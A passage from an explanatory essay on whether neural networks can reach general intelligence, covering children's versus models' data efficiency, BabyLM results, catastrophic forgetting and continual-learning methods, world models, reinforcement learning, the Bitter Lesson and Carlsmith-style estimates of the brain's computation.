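This weakens the third premise, because the child may learn quickly thanks to an inherited head start. But it also gives the critic a new argument. Evolution never selected anyone for driving, yet a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. If the inheritance helps with driving, it must be quite general, and it could be what networks lack. The small size of the genome shows only that the inheritance could be written down in under a gigabyte. It could still be very hard to find, just as a secret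 key is hard to guess even though it is much shorter.

### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, replies that words are the wrong unit. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun reckoned in 2024 that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying some 10 bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

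He compared this with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. On these figures, the four-year-old has received more than fifty times as much data as the model.

In later talks LeCun reduced the rate to about 1 byte a second per fibre, which gives the child about 10^14 bytes. The lower rate fits better with measurements. Scaling up from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or a little over 1 byte per fibre. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, also come to roughly 10^14 bytes, so by this estimate the child and the model receive about the same amount of data.

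Counting bytes overstates how much a child has to learn from, because most of them are not informative. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred megabytes and learns almost nothing. Children born blind get none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk at close to the usual age and grow up to reason as well as anyone else. They do have touch, hearing and people who respond to them, so the senses may still matter a great deal, but the volume of visual data can't be what lets a child learn a language from so few words. LeCun, however, concludes from his estimate that text carries too little information for human-level intelligence and that machines should learn from video.

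### Learning from a few examples

A trained language model often needs very little data for a new task. Someone can put a few examples in the input, and the model follows the pattern with its weights unchanged. This is called in-context learning. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, together with a word list and only about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit in such experiments came from the example sentences and very little from the explanations of grammar.

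This is the best of the three replies. A learner that only stored particular cases could not have done it, and there is almost no Kalamang on the internet to store. On this view, the huge training set gives a model the ability to learn, so the right comparison for a child is a trained model, not an untrained one.

Models need a lot of data to acquire the ability to learn in context, though. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) could not use in-context tests on models with child-sized training sets, because the ability had not developed reliably. They cite a study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) of "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 20 to 40 times what a child hears by age twelve. Children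 have this ability much earlier, and neither evolution nor eyesight has been shown to fully explain why. A model also loses what it learned in context once the input is gone, unless someone trains the model to retain it.

### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM contest has been testing how much a network can learn from a human amount of language since 2023. Under the rules in Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues' *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the main tracks allow fewer than 100 million or fewer than 10 million words, and a new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. Since 2025, models may go through their training text at most ten times.

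The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports 86% on a similar test in Quebec French for a model trained only on French, so such scores are not limited to English.

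These scores are surprisingly good. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 74% and 81% for two ordinary models that had read about 230 billion words, over 2,000 times as many as GPT-BERT. For basic grammar, most of the apparent gap came from the way people had been training their models. GPT-BERT did have some advantages over a child, since it read its text repeatedly and a much larger language model had written about a third of that text.

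Children still do better than neural networks on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Someone who went by word order would move the first "is" and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children almost never make this mistake. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) found that networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children preferred questions formed by word order. The models in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) were trained on up to 50 million words but hardly did better than chance on questions, as Bazin and colleagues point out. Increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help.

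Bazin and colleagues also found no consistent difference between models trained on speech to children and models trained on Wikipedia. They infer that children and language models work differently, which seems right for models of this kind and size. They do not conclude that children must have inborn rules of grammar. Commercial chatbots form such questions easily, so networks can learn the rule, but nobody has trained one to form them reliably from only what a three-year-old hears.

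Progress in the contest has been slow. In 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baselines, which included GPT-BERT. The best baseline scored 63.0 on the language tasks and the best new entry 58.4. Adding pictures hasn't helped so far. No entry with pictures beat the baselines in 2024, and the only one submitted in 2025 did worse than the baselines, though Charpentier and colleagues think the form in which they supplied the images may be part of the reason.

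Two entries from 2026 show where improvements come from. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a transformer that handles the relations between words separately from the words themselves. It beat matched standard models on grammar, and its best version ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track when the paper was written. Better built-in structure can evidently replace some data. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) raised the average score on the public tasks from 38.9 to 50.2 and led the multilingual track at the time of writing. About six of those points came from joining short snippets into longer passages. Nearly three more came from using another language model to shorten and translate the text. Because that model had trained on trillions of tokens, this part of the gain is weak evidence about what can be learned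 from the amount of language a child receives.

### One child's camera

For a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues used a real child's experience instead of a collection of suitable texts. They took 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life, from a camera that an Australian boy called Sam wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly by his parents.

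They trained one network to turn frames into lists of numbers and another to do the same for utterances. Training pushed the two lists closer together when a frame and an utterance came from the same moment, and farther apart when they didn't. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the list for "ball" ends up close to the lists for pictures of balls.

To test the model, Vong's team gave it a word and four frames from Sam's recordings and had it pick the frame that matched the word. It was right 62% of the time on 22 words, where guessing would score 25%. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67%. When the researchers trained the model on shuffled pairs, so that words no longer went with what Sam was seeing, its score fell to about chance. The original model scored only 35% on pictures of objects against a white background, which looked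 quite unlike Sam's recordings.

A network can learn to connect common nouns to objects from a small part of one child's experience, with no inborn knowledge of what words refer to. It doesn't need millions of captions to do this. But naming balls and cars is much simpler than understanding sentences. The model also had help that the child didn't, because adults had already divided the speech into written words and it could go over the same moments repeatedly. The child, unlike the model, could pick up a ball and see what happened.

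### A cost or a barrier

A machine can surpass people even if it needs more data than they do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from 29 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. The program needed over a hundred times as many, but it became much stronger than any human player. Its inefficiency hardly mattered, because a computer can play Go very quickly and the rules always determine who has won. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of mathematics with automatic proof-checking and software with good tests.

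Text is more limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans. To halve V4-Pro's data term again, DeepSeek would need about 390 trillion tokens on Hoffmann's figures, which is more than all of that text, or 220 trillion on the revised ones, which is most of it. Developers can keep improving their models with repeated text, synthetic text, video and reinforcement learning, but not for long by collecting more web pages.

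The gap matters most where examples are rare and nobody can simulate them. A rare disease may have only fifty known patients, and a new branch of science begins with a handful of odd results. A human expert can sometimes make progress from so little. To do the same, a machine would have to draw on what it learned elsewhere, as Gemini did with Kalamang, or run its own experiments. If it could do neither, it would fall short of general intelligence under any definition that, like Majumdar's, limits the number of examples.

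The gap in data needs would be a barrier only if there were some ability that networks could neither learn from any obtainable amount of data nor transfer from other subjects. Question formation seemed to be such an ability in models trained on 50 million words, but larger models learned it. Existing comparisons support the weaker claim that networks need far more data than people for most of what they learn, and that in some fields nobody will be able to supply enough unless the methods improve.

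## What brains have that learning machines may lack

A common explanation for the gap between children and networks is that brains have something networks are missing. Critics disagree about what it is, but most of their arguments have the same form:

1. Human brains have X.
2. General intelligence requires X.
3. Today's networks lack X, and more training won't give it to them.

Therefore, more training won't make today's networks generally intelligent.

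If X were "being made of living cells", the first and third premises would be true, but nobody has shown that the second is. Critics often support only the first half of the third premise, but a network that lacks an ability today may gain it from more data or a modest change in the training method. If engineers can build X into a machine that learns from data, the argument shows only that they have more work to do.

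One ability that learning machines may lack is framing their own problems. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that people choose the data, the network's design, the training task and the prompt, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. He gives the example of a draughts board with two opposite corners removed, where the problem is to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Someone could try arrangements for years, or could notice that it is impossible because every domino covers one black and one red square, while the missing corners are the same colour. Roitblat thinks that current models can repeat such insights but not have new ones. But people didn't design their own brains either. Adjusting parameters is a simple process, but so is natural selection, and a simple process can produce something complicated.

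### Catastrophic forgetting

Adults keep learning all their lives, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones. Developers can't give a model this ability just by continuing to train it, because training on new material damages what the model learned before.

A network with two weights shows why. Suppose it judges whether an animal can fly:

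output = w₁ × (is it a bird?) + w₂ × (does it sing?)

Both weights are 0.5. A robin is a bird and sings, so the output is 1, which is correct. The network then learns about penguins, which are birds but neither sing nor fly. It outputs 0.5 for a penguin when the answer should be 0. Only w₁ contributed to the error, so training reduces w₁ to 0. The output for a penguin is now correct, but the output for a robin has dropped to 0.5, even though the training included nothing new about robins.

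The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 give the correct output for both birds, and the network can learn them by alternating between lessons on the two birds. If each lesson fully corrects the error and divides the correction equally between the weights involved, the output for a robin is 0.5 after the first penguin lesson, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and it continues to approach 1.

In larger networks the damage can be much worse. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1. They then trained it only on sums involving 2. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds, to 1% within ten, and to zero within fifteen.

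People forget less abruptly than neural networks do when they learn something new. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They lost the old pairs gradually. But some animals may be more like networks. Rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, took as long to relearn the 40-second delay as they had to learn it the first time. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

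A neural network stores what it learns about many things in one shared set of weights. This sharing makes networks useful, since training on robins can improve performance on wrens, but it also causes forgetting when the same training damages what the network had learned about penguins.

### Two memory systems

In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a man known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form new memories of facts or events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intellect seemed intact.

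In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) explained such cases by proposing that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an event quickly and later reactivates the memory many times in the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain. Each reactivation changes the neocortex a little, so new memories mix with old ones, as the robin and penguin lessons did when they alternated. In *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, O'Reilly and Norman add that the hippocampus limits interference by keeping the patterns for different events separate, while the neocortex uses overlapping patterns to capture what many events have in common.

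Experiments on rats support the idea that memories gradually stop depending on the hippocampus. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience remembered nothing of it, but rats damaged later did much better. If memories only faded with time, the rats damaged later should have done worse. In people with severe damage, memory loss can extend back 15 years or more. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory, but according to DeepMind's Dharshan Kumaran, quoted by R&D World, it inspired the memory buffer in the company's game-playing networks. The buffer stored recent play and replayed it in mixed order.

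H.M.'s case also tests the second premise. He could hold a conversation and reason about what was in front of him, so a mind can be intelligent from moment to moment without making new long-term memories of events. But he couldn't have started a new career that depended on remembering last week's meetings. Continual learning is unnecessary for many single tasks but very important for work that lasts months. H.M. could still learn some skills by practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, but a model with fixed weights cannot learn this way.

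### Prompts, notes and new weights

A language model can adapt through in-context learning, but it loses what it learned once the input is gone. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a patient like H.M., who remembers the distant past and experiences the present but has no memory of the time in between.

External memory fills part of the gap. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that save notes between sessions, build libraries of reusable skills and revise their own instructions after a failure. A model working as an office assistant could write down that a client always pays late, and read the note before sending the next invoice. This works well for facts, but it is less clear that it is enough for a skill such as judging when a client is about to leave, which an experienced colleague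 may be unable to put into words.

Changing the weights is harder. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested this with invented facts in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty such facts one after another, then asked new questions about the first nineteen, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into liquid.

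| Training for each new fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Matching answers written in advance by a copy of the model that could see the fact | 13% |
| The model writes answers, and the copy corrects them | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and consequences | 46% |

The original model scored 91% when the fact was in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient. Whether the model retained an earlier fact depended mostly on how it was trained on later ones. When that training consisted of repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about an earlier fact, compared with 44% to 48% when the training was varied. Even when repetitive training had made the model fail every question about a fact, the log-probability it gave to the plain statement of that fact had typically kept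 69% of its original rise.

Other methods do better with skills than with facts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and pupil. Only the teacher has an expert's solution in its prompt. The pupil attempts the task, and training moves its choices towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with expert solutions in its prompt. Because the pupil trains on its own attempts, its behaviour changes less than if it copied the expert directly. A single model trained this way on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence kept all three skills, while a model trained in the ordinary way lost each skill once training on the next began.

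*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared self-distillation with seven other methods. Only self-distillation finished a sequence of three subjects with every score at or above its starting level. A method that rewrote only the prompt gained almost 40% on finance questions, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. But self-distillation was poor at replacing facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. This is to be expected, since a method that keeps a model close to its earlier version also preserves its old mistakes. Reinforcement learning was best at updating facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

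Google's "sleep" method is closer to the theory of two memory systems. While awake, the model holds new information in parts that change quickly. During sleep it takes no input, unlocks unused weights and trains them on what it recently learned, so the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old. It then "dreams" by writing its own practice material and training on it. After reading a passage once, a model trained this way answered 48.9% of questions about it without seeing it again. The same model scored 31.9% without reading the passage, 33.4% after ordinary training on it, and 46.7% with SEAL, an earlier method in which models also write their own training data. Without dreaming the score was 35.7%, so most of the gain came from the practice material. Behrouz and colleagues also had a model learn Kalamang and Manchu in sequence, and with three stages of sleep it did nearly as well as when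 it learned each language separately.

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and nobody has published evidence that such a method can keep a leading model learning for a year. Google described the sleep method publicly on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that the method works within a fixed design and rules that people set. In Georgia Tech's Synapse, another model writes practice articles and questions about new events. Inc. Russia reported that Synapse raised a Llama model's accuracy on invented events to 73.67%, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives, but that looking up exact numbers in a database still worked better.

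In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that they had GPT-6 Astra directly edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Two weeks later, a group led from Illinois reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited itself and improved from 57.2% to 63.8% on maths problems, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez told Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, that Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people had edited models' weights.

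The third premise is therefore about half right for continual learning. More training of the usual kind doesn't produce it, but new training methods partly do. Developers can also keep the old data and retrain the model, which no brain can do. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models with up to 10 billion weights learned from large amounts of new text with almost no loss, because the developers mixed in a little of the old text. A company could collect what a million copies of its model encountered and train all of them on it every few months. That would be slower and more expensive than an employee learning from one mistake, but each copy would benefit from the mistakes of all the others.

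### World models

A world model predicts what will happen, including what would happen if one acted differently. Yann LeCun thinks that predicting text is a bad way to get one. He argues that if each word a model writes has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, independent of the others, an answer of 100 words has a 37% chance of being entirely right, and one of 1,000 words has a 0.004% chance. But the errors aren't independent, and a model that writes a chain of thought can notice a mistake and correct it. Models regularly produce long pieces of working software, which would be almost impossible if this calculation were accurate.

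LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including how each leaf on a tree moves. JEPA turns its input into a shorter description and predicts only the next description, so it can ignore the leaves and keep track of a car. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it hadn't seen before on command, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. This is good evidence that the approach helps with handling objects, but it doesn't show that text models lack a world model.

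Learning to predict can evidently give a system a model of the world, but that model can fail when something changes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It had never seen a board, but the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its moves changed to match. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist, and closing 1% of the streets reduced its accuracy to 67%.

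### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". In their view, systems that imitate people will run out of useful human data and can't discover much that people don't know. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from the results, such as a health assistant that tracks whether its advice improves someone's sleep. Their main example was AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof-checking program.

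Brains do learn like this. In temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, the learner uses a measure of surprise:

surprise = reward + reward now expected − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a monkey knows that a light means one unit of juice is coming. Its surprise at each moment is the juice it gets, plus the juice it now expects, minus the juice it expected just before. When the light appears, the surprise is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice fails to arrive, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys follows this pattern.

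The third premise is weak here, because developers already train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and software. How far this method will spread to other fields is an open question. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a new school curriculum may take ten years to show its effects, and even then people may disagree about whether it worked. Experience doesn't guarantee fast learning. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, as Transformer points out, while a teenager needs only a few dozen hours to learn to drive. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since new drivers have many accidents, but people clearly have something more than the ability to learn from experience.

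### Drives and bodies

An agent that learns from rewards needs something that determines what is rewarding. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch during life and a small part that evolution wired to produce drives such as hunger, curiosity and social feelings. The small part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. He expects AGI to come from a system organised like this and doubts that language models will reach it. Newborns prefer face-like arrangements of blobs to other patterns within minutes of birth, which fits the idea that an innate part of the brain directs learning.

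Byrnes doesn't think general intelligence needs every human drive. A machine could do without hunger or affection, though leaving out affection might make it dangerous. Curiosity is more likely to be necessary, because it makes an agent explore when no reward is in sight. Engineers have built simple versions of it. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded a program for finding scenes it couldn't yet predict, and it beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare. But such programs can get stuck watching a screen of random noise, because it never becomes predictable. A good set of drives may therefore be hard to find, but nothing about neural networks prevents engineers from adding one.

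In 2023, Anthony Zador and more than twenty colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Machines are worse than squirrels at moving through trees. Zador and his colleagues argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language and abstract reasoning evolved over only a short time, so the older skills are probably the foundation for the newer ones.

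This supports the first premise, and half of the third, much better than it supports the second. Children with spinal muscular atrophy may never crawl or walk, yet Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported in 2002 that their language can develop early. This shows that language doesn't require skilled movement, but the children can still see, hear and influence the people around them, so it isn't evidence that a mind could develop without any contact with the world. A body matters most if AGI means doing most human jobs, many of which are physical, and less for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

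### Built-in concepts and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that minds use rules with variables, which ordinary networks don't reliably learn. In one of his examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but all of its training examples end in 0. People who see 0010 → 0010 and 1010 → 1010 expect 1111 → 1111, but a simple network outputs 1110. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the incoming signal. The signal from the last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights from that digit never changed, and more examples ending in 0 wouldn't change them.

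In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues similarly argued that people learn quickly because they start with basic ideas about objects and other minds, and build new concepts by combining old ones. But in 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni weakened the case for building symbols into AI systems. They trained an ordinary transformer on thousands of small invented languages, each with its own word meanings. Given a new language, it combined the words about as systematically as people did. It still failed completely on some standard tests with longer answers or new sentence structures.

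Marcus prefers a hybrid of networks and symbolic programs. Today's systems have partly become hybrids, because a language model can write and run a program that copies binary numbers. Marcus counts this as support for his view, and he is right that symbols help. But the model learned from data how to write the program, so the usefulness of symbols doesn't count against learned systems as a route to general intelligence.

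### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a machine. This helps at first, but a general method that uses far more computation later overtakes it. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs based on human strategy, and the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things, chiefly search and learning, rather than what people have already discovered.

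Four cases are a small sample, and Sutton chose them after seeing the results. They are also problems with clear scores or plenty of data. But his induction is stronger than a list of successes because he offers a cause. Computation has been getting cheaper for decades, so a method that can use more of it improves each year, while a rule written by an expert does not. The lesson should hold as long as computation keeps getting cheaper and the method has enough data.

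It doesn't follow that the current general method will be enough. Frank Rosenblatt designed a learning machine called the perceptron in the late 1950s, but by 1971 researchers had set such machines aside in favor of hand-written rules. Someone judging by successes in 1975 would have bet on the rules. Winning systems also contain much human design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people had designed convolutional networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture.

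The lesson therefore counts against Marcus's older proposals and any plan to hand-code what children know, but it is consistent with continual learning, better world models and learning from experience, since these are themselves general methods of learning. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said that language models depend heavily on human knowledge and may eventually be surpassed by systems that learn from experience.

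Biologists also disagree about scale. In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) argues that brains reached higher levels of intelligence through changes in architecture, not just size. He proposes four levels, represented by rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans, each with its own way of distributing feedback. But Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts of brain cells suggest that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If she is right, much of the difference between people and monkeys could come from scale.

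### The return to research

Several prominent researchers have left large companies to work on alternatives. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs to develop world models that can predict the effects of actions. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which works on reinforcement learning. Large companies are working on these ideas too, and Google DeepMind announced plans for very large world models at the start of 2025.

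Ilya Sutskever thinks that models generalise much worse than people and that making everything a hundred times bigger wouldn't fix this. He co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet, the network that made the power of scaling obvious in 2012, but he now describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

He may be right about generalisation, but Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Research and scale are also hard to separate, because researchers usually need large experiments to tell whether a new idea works. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computation language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, though most of the recent progress still came from using more computation.

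Sutskever is sceptical of the current recipe, not of neural networks or learning from data. In the late 2025 interview, he expected a system that learns as well as a person, and later surpasses people, within five to twenty years.

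## How much computation it takes to match a brain

Computation is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two real-valued numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s at the low precision that neural networks use. If matching a brain takes about that many, the processing speed has been available for years, but if it takes a million times as many, one artificial brain would need a million of these chips.

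In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) looked for evidence in the brain and consulted more than 30 experts to find out how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that people can do. He compared this with planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Someone who calculates how many bricks could replace the steel might conclude that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

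### Counting signals

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Carlsmith reasoned that a process inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it affects the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduced every neuron's signalling could therefore match the brain's abilities, even if it left out most of the cell's chemistry.

He took the brain to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and the average neuron to fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second. The number of spikes arriving at synapses each second is then

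- at the low end: 10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13
- at the high end: 10^15 × 1 = 10^15

In the simplest model, processing each spike that arrives at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's total. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP in case the effect is more complicated, so the synapses need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He allowed another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether its inputs make it fire, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how electric currents through the cell's membrane produce a spike. He expected many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary.

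If a brain has 10^14 synapses, each receives one spike a second, and each spike takes 10 FLOP to process, the synapses require 10^15 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons requires another 10,000 FLOP/s, the neurons add 10^15 FLOP/s, bringing the total to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Learning takes computation too. Carlsmith thought it would probably fit within the same range, partly because many changes to synapses happen much more slowly than spikes. Brains also use chemical signals that spread between cells, electric fields, and cells other than neurons. These may well matter to behaviour, but they are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than spikes, so he didn't expect them to account for most of the computation. If anything, he thought his range was too high, because neurons are noisy and many of them do overlapping work.

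### What a single neuron computes

The biggest uncertainty in this calculation is how much computation one neuron does. If real neurons did no more than the units of an artificial network, about one FLOP per incoming spike would be enough.

In a 2021 paper in *Neuron*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how many layers an artificial network needs to match a single neuron. They built a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex and fed random spikes into more than a thousand synapses on its dendrites. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. A close match took five to eight layers, largely because of the neuron's NMDA receptors. These respond strongly to a signal only if the nearby stretch of dendrite is already active, so inputs arriving together can have more effect than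 the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith noted that a similar model in an earlier version of the paper could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or ten thousand times the most he had allowed.

The study shows that one neuron is not equivalent to one artificial unit, so comparing a brain's neuron count with a network's unit count is misleading. It is much weaker evidence that a machine needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Imitating a device with a neural network can take far more computation than doing the device's job. A network trained to multiply two four-digit numbers might use thousands of operations where a chip needs one. An intelligent machine may also not need to reproduce the timing of each spike to the millisecond. But the networks imitated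 a simulation with fixed synapses, and a living neuron that learns could be more complicated. Researchers can't yet settle this by observation, because they can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving.

### Other ways to estimate

A second approach takes a part of the brain whose job a program can roughly do, and scales up the program's computation to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations a second. The rest of the brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells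 need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20. As with the single neuron, the higher estimate may mostly reflect the computation needed to imitate the cells rather than to do the same job.

Carlsmith did a similar calculation for the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The network isn't as good as a person, and he guessed that closing the gap might take 100 times as much, or 10^12. He also guessed that this kind of task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

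10^12 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s, and 10^12 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses for these inputs give answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He called some of the inputs "very made-up" and gave the results less weight than his count of signals.

A third approach starts from energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature T and a physical constant k. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

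k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. It can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ideal computer running on the same power as a brain could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit. The limit would be about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits, and about 10^19 FLOP/s if the computer multiplied numbers the way today's chips do.

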